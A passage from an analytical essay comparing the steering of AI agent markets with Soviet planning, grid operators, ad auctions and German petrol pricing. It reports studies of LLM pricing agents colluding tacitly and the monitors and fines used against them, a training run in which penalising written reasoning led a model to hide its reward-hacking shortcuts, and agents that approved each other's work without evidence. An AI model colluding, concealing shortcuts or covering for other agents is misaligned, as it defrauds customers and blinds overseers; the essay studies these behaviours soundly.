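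Liu and colleagues then changed the rules. In one variant, agents could see which family of models a trading partner belonged to, the kind of disclosure an overseer might require to build trust. Trade between families fell sharply, and neither the work nor the agents' wealth improved. In another variant, the program replaced agents six times as fast, and both the work and the agents' wealth got much worse. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce the disputes over payment.

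### Keeping prices high

Sellers collude when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level. Fear of a price war can sustain collusion even if the sellers never communicate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer first tested language models for collusion, in work that appeared in 2024. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, and each saw only past prices and its own sales and profits. The competitive level was $1.47, the equilibrium price if the firms had met just once. A single owner of both firms would have charged about $1.92.

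The agents charged more than $1.47 under both prompts Fish and her colleagues tried, although neither mentioned collusion. The prompt that warned against undermining profitability brought profits close to the monopoly level. The other, which pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, led to lower prices. In a test that nobody could run on a human manager, the researchers then rewound some of the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a worry about price wars, and found that it set higher prices than before.

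In another experiment from 2024, Ryan Lin and colleagues gave two firms a choice of two goods. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that each firm withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply, without the agents communicating.

Later work has reproduced the effect on prices. Garra found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports the effect for a model with only seven billion parameters, even when prices began within five cents of the competitive level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 settled at a price of $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive level.

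Keppo and colleagues argue that such collusion is fragile because real firms differ. Prices were only 10 per cent too high when one of the two agents considered only the current round, and 7 per cent too high when one had no access to its rival's past prices. A language model paired with an older kind of learning algorithm never settled on a high price. But a larger and a smaller version of the same model did settle on one, with the smaller following the larger.

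Adding sellers brought prices closer to the competitive level, but by less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. Three agents settled at $2.00, exactly what a single owner of all three firms would have charged. Four settled at $1.63, while five never settled and ended at about $1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all these prices with a competitive price of $1.47, which puts the five-seller price just 3 per cent above it. But the competitive price falls as sellers join. With five sellers, the same demand formula gives about $1.31, so $1.51 is still 15 per cent above the competitive price.

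### Two firms and two goods

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used Lin's market for the most direct test of steering to date. Each round, two firms decide how much to make of goods A and B, up to 100 units in all. The first firm's costs are $40 per unit of A and $50 per unit of B, and the second firm's are reversed. In Lin's version, the price of each good is $100 minus half the total quantity, so a firm that makes more also lowers its rival's price.

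If the firms compete, in equilibrium each makes about 47 units of the good it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. The price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800. Either could gain $200 more in the next round by making 20 units of its rival's good, so the division lasts only if both firms expect retaliation or never consider doing so.

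Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure collusion in two ways. For each good, they add up the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.54 in the competitive equilibrium above and 1 if a single firm makes everything. For each firm, they divide the standard deviation of its two quantities by their mean, which gives 0.27 in equilibrium and 1 if the firm makes only one good. They then score each run from 0 to 4 by how far the two numbers exceed their competitive values. A run scores 4, for severe collusion, if the first number is more than 80 per cent above its competitive value. When the firms divide the market completely, it is 86 per cent above.

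The score can miss other ways of colluding. Suppose each firm made 30 units of each good. The price would again be $70, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than it could by competing. But production would be evenly spread, so the score would be 0.

### No rules, a prohibition and fines

The experiment had three regimes. With no rules, the prompts told the agents to maximise their firm's long-run profit. Under the prohibition, the prompts also told them not to collude, divide the market or restrict output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring, but firms that disobeyed faced no penalty.

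Under the outside rules, a program checked the firms' quantities each round for patterns such as concentration, specialisation and sudden parallel changes. When it found one, it first warned the firm. If the pattern continued, it fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of that round's profit and could eventually suspend the firm. Firms that changed their behaviour for several rounds regained good standing.

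A fine deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it at least equals the gain from colluding. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which is enough if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56 per cent of rounds. At the 75 per cent rate, the firm needs to expect a fine in only 26 per cent of rounds.

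The researchers ran 90 markets under each regime, using three models in matching and mixed pairs. The table gives the average collusion score for each pair.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Prohibition | Outside rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, both | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
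| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition made little difference overall. It seems to have helped when both agents were Grok and backfired when both were GPT-5 Mini, though each of these averages covers only 15 runs. The outside rules reduced the score for every pair, through frequent punishment as well as threats. The program imposed 427 fines, and it issued at least one warning, fine or suspension in 81 of the 90 markets.

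How much customers gained is less clear. The program detects the same patterns that the score measures, so firms could improve their score by spreading production across both goods while still making too little of each. Total profits fell by 16 per cent compared with no rules, but some of that fall came from the fines. In the worst case, the rules could do harm. If two firms switched from dividing the market to making 30 units of each good, customers would still pay $70, and the firms would waste $300 per good because half the units would come from the firm with the higher costs.

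Under the outside rules, firms also received notices from the program advising them to "diversify across commodities" and stating how many more clean rounds they needed, while firms under the prohibition received no feedback. To separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, researchers would need to test a regime with the notices alone.

### Conflicting evidence on instructions

In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two GPT-5 Mini agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, but 29 per cent less than that price when given a simple instruction to avoid collusion. In the two-goods market, by contrast, the same model's collusion score rose when collusion was prohibited.

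In one market, an agent that sets a single price can obey by lowering it, while in the other, an agent that must not specialise has to make more of a good that costs it $10 extra per unit, even though it is instructed in the same prompt to maximise profit. Wording may matter too, since the prohibition was a formal notice with several clauses.

GPT-5 Mini also played the pricing game badly. Its usual price of $2.31 was well above what a monopolist would charge, and by the demand formula it earned the firms only 7 per cent more than the competitive price would have. After the instruction, the agents charged $1.04 for a product that cost $1.00 to make. They charged almost the same when told to care only about the current round, with no mention of collusion. So the instruction may have made them neglect profit rather than compete sensibly, and a firm would not keep such an agent for long. The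 result also comes from only five runs.

Garra compared several remedies in one market, using an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. With the prompt that led to higher prices, the index was 0.57. A warning that the market was under surveillance lowered it to 0.24. A penalty that grew with a firm's past overcharging lowered it to 0.08, even though the agents saw only the effect on their profits and not the formula. A third seller that picked random prices around $1.47 lowered it to −0.37. Using the other prompt, without a regulator, lowered it to −0.17.

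These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs, but the effects are in the same direction as in the two-goods experiment. Penalties reduced collusion more than warnings did. The results also suggest that a firm's own instructions to its agent can affect collusion more than either.

The results may conflict partly because the experiments used different kinds of instruction. Instructions about manner, such as bargaining hard in Project Deal or being honest in Diagon, did little. The effect of prohibitions ranged from none to far too strong, perhaps because they compete with an order to maximise profit. Instructions that changed the objective worked more predictably. When Keppo and colleagues told both DeepSeek agents to maximise only the current round's profit, prices fell from 22 per cent above the competitive level to almost exactly that level.

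### Changing what agents want

An overseer can change the aims of AI agents as well as their rewards, which Soviet planners could not do with their managers. It could fine firms whose agents collude, or require pricing agents to ignore future rounds so that fear of a price war no longer keeps prices up.

The second approach, telling agents to ignore the future, needs less knowledge of the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their program's thresholds using the competitive and monopoly outcomes, which they could calculate because they had chosen the costs and the demand. Garra's penalty also depended on knowing both benchmark prices. A real overseer would have to ask the firms for their costs, and every firm that wanted to avoid a fine would have reason to exaggerate them. Telling agents to ignore the future requires none of these figures, but it would make them bad at decisions that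 need foresight, such as how much stock to hold.

An overseer that relies on instructions also has to know what they are. Firms profit from collusion and can rewrite a prompt in seconds, and Keppo and colleagues consider it impractical at present to check prompts. Fines need only a record of what firms sold and at what price. (Who should be legally liable when agents collude without instructions to do so is another matter.)

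AI agents might collude without their firms intending it. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents whose prompts a program had revised to increase profit. They colluded more stably than ordinary agents, and their collusion carried over to markets they had not seen. A firm that tuned its agent this way might never read the revised prompt closely enough to notice that it led to collusion.

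Training by the developer would be harder for a firm to undo, and one change could affect every firm that used the model. None of these experiments tried it; they altered prompts, notes, rewards or the choice of model. Project Deal shows that the choice of model can change prices when instructions on style do not. But those models differed in bargaining skill, and it is unclear whether a developer could give a model a reluctance to collude as reliably.

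The agents' memory may also need attention. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without the evidence their rules required. Most continued after learning that the reward for this had ended, but stopped when Cahyono wiped their memories. These agents were not trading, but sellers' agents that keep notes on their rivals might also be slow to respond to a new fine.

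### Larger, longer and more open markets

Two firms that divide a market in an experiment face no new competitors. In a real market, a price of $70 for something that costs $40 to make would attract other producers, unless entry was expensive. Real firms can also talk to each other, merge, move sales out of the overseer's sight or lobby for a higher threshold, none of which the experimental firms could do. Regulators already have some experience of this from simpler pricing software.

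These experiments may also miss effects that appear only over time. Project Deal lasted a week, among colleagues who would meet again at work and had little reason to cheat one another. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from earlier trades, so a restaurant that lied about its awards lost no customers later. Detection rules are especially likely to become less effective over time. A program that detects collusion by looking for specialisation works until firms find a way to collude without specialising, and more capable agents than the 2025 models in these experiments would probably find one sooner.

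All the overseers in these experiments also had an unusually convenient goal, competitive behaviour, which economic theory defines precisely once costs and demand are known. Their fines and prompts affected only the market in which the researchers tested them. A city that wants cleaner air has to choose its own target and follow the effects of its policy into other markets. If its charge leads hauliers to buy electric vans, for example, the price of vans may rise for other firms that need them.

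## The record of planned economies

The overseers in these experiments dealt with the same agents for at most a few hundred rounds. Soviet planners set factory targets for about sixty years, so managers had plenty of time to learn how to get around them. Historians can now study much of this in detail because Russia opened many Soviet archives in the 1990s. The best evidence covers the 1930s to the early 1960s.

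### A year of Soviet planning

The planners' main tool was the material balance, a table that set the sources of a product (output, imports and stocks) against its uses. If factories asked for 1,100 tons of steel and only 1,000 were available, the planners had to cut somebody's allocation or order more steel. Making more steel required more ore and coal, which upset the balances for those materials. In the earlier example of steel and electricity, a planner who stopped after the first correction would leave consumers 10 per cent short of both.

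As P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* explains, a plan counted as feasible if the resources existed and suppliers' output matched what other producers needed. It could still be far from the best one. The balances also left out most products. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) compares 12 million identifiable goods with fewer than 30,000 balances. Gregory and Harrison's *Allocation under Dictatorship* (2005) reports that in the early 1930s the most comprehensive balances at Gosplan, the state planning commission, covered only 30 raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery.

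*Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) reconstructs the Soviet planning calendar for the 1930s. In the summer, the centre issued a few figures for the whole economy. In the autumn, ministries divided their tasks among branches such as metals and wool, and bargained with Gosplan over what they would produce and receive. The government approved the national plan around the new year. Factories agreed their main targets between January and March, after the plan year had begun. Factories worked mainly to quarterly plans, which went through the same steps in about six weeks.

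The ministries and factories did much of the planning themselves. Gosplan had about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, while each ministry had between 1,000 and 8,000. Ministries often drafted the decrees that Gosplan then sent them, and factories often drafted the ones they received from the branch offices above them.

### Plans that were never final

Researchers have found only one finalised annual plan in the ministry archives, for light industry in 1939. The others were drafts, which almost any superior could change. In 1937, the metals office raised one steel plant's quarterly target for marketed output by 30 per cent halfway through the quarter. The aviation minister complained in 1946 that it was better to have one plan "than to change it twenty times".

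Factories and regions responded with thousands of petitions. When the Gorky region asked to cut its timber target from 25 to 23 million cubic metres, the chairman of Gosplan and several other senior officials met in Moscow to consider the request. They refused it but gave the region 50 more tractors. Officials also passed decisions upwards to avoid blame. One Politburo meeting in 1932 had 171 items on its agenda, and Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934.

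Better computers would have sped up the balancing, but many of the changes to the plans were deliberate. Stalin valued his freedom to revise plans, and in 1929 he purged Gosplan of specialists who argued for realistic targets. Gregory and Harrison describe the regime as "indifferent to calculation". Its record is a poor test of Mises's prediction that planners could not calculate without market prices, because its rulers hardly tried to calculate.

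Some officials did experiment, though crudely. The head of supply for heavy industry said he would give one branch 100 units and another 90, then reverse the amounts the next quarter to see what happened. Lange's board would have learned from such trials by watching how orders responded to prices, but this official had only requests from factories, which routinely inflated them.

### Output made to fit the measure

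A cartoon in the Soviet magazine *Krokodil* shows a nail factory meeting its target, set by weight, with a single gigantic nail. People often retell the joke as history.

Party investigations, which Harrison studied in *Forging Success* (2010), provide better evidence. At the end of 1960, officials in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating. Some had no roofs. The same thing had happened the year before, and repairs to the housing added in 1959 cost 11 million roubles.

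Managers had strong reasons to put quantity first. A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of target could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. In 1937, the government ordered officials to judge factories by finished goods that met quality standards instead of by gross output. Markevich and Gregory doubt that such orders could work, because many factories had targets only for output and product mix, and filled in the rest of the plan afterwards for the record.

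### Why strong rewards starve other work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this pattern in 1991. Suppose a factory can count the doors a joiner makes but can't check how well she seals them. She takes some pride in her work, so on a fixed wage she spends time on both. If the factory pays her a bonus for each door, she earns less for every hour she spends sealing.

In a simple version of their model, the best bonus for an extra door is

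b = v − k × s,

where v is the value of the door, s is the value of an hour of sealing, and k is the number of hours of sealing she gives up to make the door. If the door is worth £50, an hour of sealing is worth £60 and she gives up half an hour, the best bonus is £20. If she gives up a full hour, the formula gives −£10, so the factory should not reward extra doors at all. The full formula also reduces the bonus when output depends partly on luck and the worker dislikes risk.

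Paying more for output therefore makes the problem worse. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to colleagues on fixed pay. A Soviet director could not divide his job this way because he was responsible for the whole factory.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google had a similar result. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and sometimes take shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

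*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. If the shortcuts themselves increased by as much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

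This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since training makes whatever scores well more likely. Still, the penalty changed how the model described its work more than it changed the work, as pressure for good reports did in Chelyabinsk.

AI models' tendency to cheat can change. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The value of such a finding to an overseer depends on whether the testers checked the work itself or relied on what the models wrote about it.

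### The ratchet

Soviet planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output. Economists call this the ratchet, and in 1980 Martin Weitzman worked out how it affects managers.

Suppose a manager earns 10 roubles for each door above her target, and the planners raise the next target by half of any excess. If she makes one extra door this year and then returns to her usual output, her target will be higher by half a door next year, a quarter the year after, an eighth the year after that, and so on. These increases add up to one door, so she eventually loses the whole 10 roubles and gains only from having had the money sooner. If she discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, that gain is worth about 1.67 roubles to her today, so she will hold back unless the extra door takes very little effort.

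A manager who expects to move to another factory has less reason to hold back, because her successor will inherit the higher target.

The archives contain plenty of evidence that producers hid their capacity. Ministries proposed modest targets to Gosplan while setting tougher ones for their own factories. The minister for heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their production plans for years with only 40 to 50 per cent of the supplies they had requested. But this evidence does not show how much of the hiding was due to the ratchet effect, because managers also needed hidden reserves in case deliveries failed or someone raised the target mid-quarter.

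### Soft budgets

A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can expect somebody else to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term, and Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later showed how even a sensible funder can end up covering a firm's losses.

Suppose a ministry spends 100 million roubles on a steelworks and then learns that it needs another 60 million. The finished works will be worth 80 million. The first 100 million is already spent, so the ministry gains 20 million by paying to finish, although the project loses 80 million overall. Managers who foresee this can propose a low cost and ask for more later. The ministry would do better to commit in advance to refusing, but managers will find that hard to believe when paying will be the better choice at the time.

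Gregory and Harrison trace the Soviet problem to the industrialisation drive of the 1930s and to Stalin's inability to commit to financial discipline. The Politburo allotted investment in roubles, and nobody seemed to know how much was built with the money.

Soft budgets weaken any attempt to steer with prices. A city's £50 charge would do little to change a haulier's route if the city also covered the haulier's losses. The problem occurs in market economies too, for example when governments rescue banks whose failure would do too much damage.

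### False accounts

Harrison studied 59 trials from a campaign against false reporting in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases that party investigators substantiated between 1943 and 1962. Where the records allow a comparison, the average fraud amounted to 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases. These were probably among the more serious cases, so the averages don't show how much a typical factory exaggerated. Harrison infers that petty exaggeration was far more common than it appears in the files.

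A customer who received no goods would notice, so large frauds usually needed the buyer's help. In the Ukrainian district of Ovruch in 1960, the state procurement office paid farms 680,000 roubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes, which the farms would supposedly store until spring. By then the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought them back" at the retail price of 1.4 million roubles. The records showed that the farms had met their plan and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the potatoes never reached the cities of eastern Ukraine.

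Harsh penalties did not prevent this kind of cover-up and may have encouraged it. From 1940, a worker who was absent without permission for 20 minutes could face criminal punishment, as could a manager who failed to report it. Workers and managers therefore protected one another. In eight ministries in 1947, almost a third of a million workers deserted their jobs, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000. The courts also punished many people who had done little wrong, so even honest workers had a reason to take part in cover-ups.

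Stalin also tried to separate reporting from production. Gosplan's leaders had to tell him the truth about output but were not responsible for production, so they had less reason to lie. They still depended on figures from the ministries, which sometimes withheld them on grounds of national security.

### Kantorovich's unused prices

During the Second World War, Kantorovich wrote a book on planning the whole Soviet economy with shadow prices, but it was not published until 1959. Officials objected that his prices resembled those in Western economics and conflicted with Marx's theory that labour determines value.

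Planners later used Kantorovich's methods for transport and some industries, but seldom to set prices across the economy. Ideology was only part of the reason. A manager has no reason to save steel, however high its shadow price, if her bonus depends on output and the ministry covers her costs. Prices calculated from inflated requests for materials would also have been wrong. According to a popular anecdote, a Leningrad carriage works used his method to cut steel waste and then got into trouble for missing its scrap-metal target.

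### Planning in an emergency

Planning did best when there were only a few goals. Soviet national output roughly doubled between 1928 and 1937, and investment quadrupled, though millions starved in the famine of 1932 and 1933. In 1942, the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks as Germany. Even then, factory reports were unreliable. In 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August target two weeks before it did.

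The United States also planned much of its war production. At first, military buyers gave orders priority ratings, but they gave so many orders top ratings that the ratings no longer showed which to fill first. From 1943, the Controlled Materials Plan instead allocated steel, copper and aluminium. The War Production Board gave each agency a share, and the agency divided it among its main contractors, who passed some on to their suppliers. Private firms still decided how to make the tanks and aircraft.

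The board could direct a vast increase in arms production by controlling only three inputs. But it started from a working market economy, people accepted shortages because the country was at war, and planners did not have to find out what consumers wanted. This case is better evidence for steering an economy with a few quantities than for planning all of it.

Chile's Cybersyn project is a more disputed case. In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to connect state enterprises to a computer in Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Software would flag unusual changes in production, and officials would discuss them in an operations room. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the network to find out where goods were short and which lorries and roads were available.

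Cybersyn's telexes helped during the strike, but people sent the messages and made the decisions, and the operations room was not yet ready. The strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, though admirers credit Cybersyn with defeating it. A coup ended the project in 1973, before anyone could learn whether it worked in ordinary times or how managers would have gamed its indicators.

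### Planning inside firms

New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* describes a common argument on the left that if Walmart and Amazon can plan so well, socialists should be able to do the same. These firms do show that planning can work on a large scale.

But Walmart, like the café chain, buys at market prices and loses customers to rivals if it plans badly. Gosplan had neither market prices nor rivals. The same essay notes a counterargument that investors now subsidise some digital services so heavily that nobody knows what they really cost, so market prices can also mislead planners inside firms.

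Firms have had failures similar to the Soviet ones. The American bank Wells Fargo set its staff demanding targets for the number of accounts they sold to each customer. Between 2009 and 2016, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank had modern computers and private shareholders, so this kind of fraud can happen without dictatorship or primitive technology. But customers, journalists and regulators could expose it, and people could move their money elsewhere.

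### East and West Germany

Germany is the closest case to a controlled comparison between planned and market economies. Before the war, what became East and West Germany shared a language, laws and industrial traditions, and their industries were about equally productive. By the late 1980s, most estimates put East German output per worker between a third and a half of the West German level.

The comparison is still imperfect because East and West Germany differed in more than their economic systems. The Soviet Union dismantled many East German factories as reparations, while West Germany received American aid. About three million people, many of them young and skilled, left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the regions had also differed before the division, for example in the size of their working class.

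These differences probably explain part of the gap, but reparations ended in 1953, and West Germany's lead persisted for decades. Skilled workers also left partly because of the system. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against East Germany's combination of central planning, state ownership and dictatorship. It can't show how much of the damage each did, or how planning would have fared in a democracy with modern computers.

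### Which failures AI agents would share

In 1990, the American socialist Robert Heilbroner wrote that "Mises was right" (quoted in Boettke, Candela and Truitt, *The Socialist Calculation Debate*). For an economy of AI agents, his verdict matters less than which parts of the Soviet system failed and why.

Slow balancing is the easiest failure to fix, because computers can now repeat the calculation in minutes. But they would also make it easier for rulers to keep changing the plan. If a planner rewrote every target each morning, firms would have even less to rely on than they did under the quarterly drafts.

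The Google run suggests that gaming a measure doesn't require a human manager or a career to protect. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day may also discover much sooner than a factory director would that it can meet a target without serving its purpose.

The ratchet depends on somebody caring about next year's target. An AI agent with no memory between jobs might not care, but its owner would. If the city tightened a pollution limit every time a haulier's agent beat it, the owner could tell the agent to cut pollution only as far as the limit required.

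Soft budgets would carry over unchanged to an economy of AI agents, because they come from the funder's position. If most deliveries in a region depended on one company's agents, the government might feel unable to let the company fail, no matter how much money it had lost or which rules it had broken.

AI agents could make false accounts either easier or harder to detect. Agents can keep complete logs, which Soviet factories did not. But many Soviet frauds came to light because an insider complained. A firm that ran both the buying and the selling agents would need no human accomplices, so an overseer could not count on an insider to report the fraud.

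## The record of markets run by algorithms

Software now sets prices or places orders in several large markets, and the firms that use it have had years to look for gaps in the rules. Most of this software is much simpler than a language model, but it trades with real money, and the overseers of these markets differ greatly in what they can see and change. The markets for electricity, online advertising, petrol and shares cover most of that range.

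### A price for every point on the grid

Generation and consumption on a power grid have to match from second to second, or the grid fails. In much of the United States, the regional grid operators that Pirrong compared to market socialism keep them matched. An operator uses the power stations' offers to draw up an hourly schedule for the next day, then recalculates every five minutes during that day which stations should run.

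ISO New England, which operates the power grid in six states, uses linear optimisation, the method used to find the best plan for doors and windows. The computer looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line, and the solution includes a price for each of more than 1,000 locations. Grid Status' *Analyzing LMPs with a Nodal Price Map* covers more than 60,000 priced locations across the country.

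Suppose a northern power station offers up to 200 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a station beside a city offers up to 200 at $50. The city needs 150 megawatts. If the line from the north can carry that much, the northern station supplies all of it and the price is $20 everywhere, ignoring the power lost on the way.

If the line can carry only 100 megawatts, the operator has to run the city station for the other 50, although the northern station has cheaper power to spare. An extra megawatt-hour would now cost $20 to supply in the north and $50 in the city, so those are the prices in the two places. The $30 difference is the shadow price of the line. If the line could carry one more megawatt, supplying the city would cost $30 an hour less.

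Real networks are harder to manage, because electricity spreads over every available path and a sale between two towns can overload a line near a third. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Locational Marginal Pricing* gives an example with three cities and four power stations in which the cheapest plan overloads one line. A buyer and seller dealing only with each other could not tell that they were causing the overload, so somebody has to solve the problem for the whole network.

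### How close the operator comes to Lange's board

Like Lange's board, the grid operator calculates prices from what producers tell it. It needs no trial and error, because each owner submits a full offer instead of one order at a time. It also gives more commands than Lange's board would have. New York's operator sends individual generators a signal every six seconds, according to GlobalSpec. As in the workshop that made doors and windows, prices alone would not be enough, because a northern station with costs of $20 would have no reason to stop at 100 megawatts.

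In other ways, the operator's job is much smaller. Owners buy their fuel in ordinary markets and risk their own money when they build a station. Kiesling argues in her essay for Knowledge Problem that Lange's scheme is unachievable because computing is different from economic calculation. The grid fits her distinction well, since the operator does the computing and the owners judge what it is worth to run a station.

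Officials set at least one value, however. ISO New England's rules limit how much the system will spend to keep spare capacity ready.

The operator can do all this because it deals with very few products, and meters record exactly who supplied what. Its goal is to minimise a sum of money, which a computer can do. It can also penalise a station that ignores its instructions.

It also needs the power to override a supplier's offer. When the line is full, the city cannot do without the city station. The owner could ask for $500 instead of $50, raising the city's bill from $7,500 an hour to $75,000. American operators therefore check whether they could meet demand without a given supplier. If they could not, they can replace its offer with an estimate of its costs. These estimates are fairly reliable, because fuel prices are public and engineers know how much fuel a station burns.

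A government can steer this market toward a new goal without changing the operator's software. Suppose the northern station burns coal and emits a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while the city station burns gas and emits 0.4 tons. A carbon charge of $60 a ton raises their costs per megawatt-hour to $80 and $74, so the operator runs the city station first. Any charge above $50 is enough to move gas ahead of coal. The government only has to set the charge, and the operator still plans the output of each station in detail.

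### Advertising auctions

When somebody searches for oak doors, a platform such as Google auctions the advertising space on the results page before the page appears. Advertisers rarely choose each bid themselves. They set a budget and a target, such as £4 of sales for every £1 spent, and software places the bids. The platform often supplies this software too.

An ordinary bidder never knowingly pays more for an advertisement than it is worth. Bidding software may do so, because it maximises the total value of the advertisements it wins while meeting its target on average. A bargain on one can therefore offset a loss on another.

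Suppose a florist and a joinery each tell their bidding software to spend no more in total on advertisements than the advertisements are worth to them. The highest bidder wins each advertisement and pays the second-highest bid. An advertisement for wedding flowers is worth £100 to the florist, and nobody else wants it, so the florist gets it for nothing. The florist's software can then bid £100 for an advertisement beside "oak doors", which is worth £1 to the florist and £99 to the joinery. The joinery's software bids £99 and loses. The florist has paid £99 for two advertisements worth £101 to it, which is within its limit. The best division would have given the second advertisement to the joinery, for a total value of £199.

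Economists measure the worst-case loss of value by the price of anarchy, which is the smallest share of the best possible value that an equilibrium can produce. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) calculates it for auctions in which winners pay their own bids. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) studies a format for selling several positions on a page, in which each winner pays roughly the next-highest bid.

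| Auction | Bidders | Worst case, as a share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Winners pay their own bids | ordinary | 86% |
| Winners pay their own bids | software | 50% |
| Winners pay their own bids | both kinds | 46% |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | software | 50% |
| Winners pay the next bid down | software | 0% |

Mehta (2022), in *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting*, found that choosing winners partly at random raises the guarantee for two bidders from 50 to about 53 per cent. But as the number of bidders grows, no auction that treats bidders alike and gives them no reason to misreport can guarantee more than half, unless the platform has other information about values.

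These are worst cases, and real auctions probably do better. A platform that accurately predicts what each advertisement is worth can get close to the best value even when both kinds of bidder take part. In the example, if the wedding advertisement had a minimum price of £50, the florist's software could not afford £99 for the other one. But a platform that knew the wedding advertisement was worth £100 could also set the minimum at £99 and keep almost all of the gain.

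Field evidence on efficiency is scarce because the platforms hold the bid data, but there is more evidence on who has power over prices. Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti found in 2019 that prices fell when advertisers bid through the same intermediary, reducing the platform's revenue (reported in Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2021). Platforms can also raise prices. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search and found that it had raised advertising prices by adjusting its auctions in steps small enough to pass for ordinary fluctuations.

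The platform therefore oversees the market very effectively, but its goal is its own revenue. Public authorities see little of how an auction works until they can demand internal documents, and the ruling against Google came almost four years after the government sued.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change within a minute to a unit of the competition authority, and apps pass the prices on to motorists. The government hoped that this would increase competition. Assad and colleagues used the reported prices from 16,027 stations between 2016 and 2018 to study what happened when stations adopted pricing software.

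Stations do not disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in behaviour. The 2021 version of the study counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures of its pricing changed within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. About 30 per cent of stations met this test. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe a later version in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version used four measures, including responses to oil prices and the weather, and identified about 20 per cent of stations as adopters. Most of the changes came in mid-2017, when suppliers began to promote the software widely in Germany.

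A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, and that change could also affect its profits. To separate the software's effect from the market's, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A high share suggests that headquarters was encouraging or subsidising the software, for reasons unrelated to any one station's circumstances.

In the later version, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 per cent. In the 2021 version, stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant rise, while prices in two-station markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, when both stations adopted. The published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Where all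 had adopted, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than where none had. The first working paper had put the rise at 28 per cent for pairs of stations.

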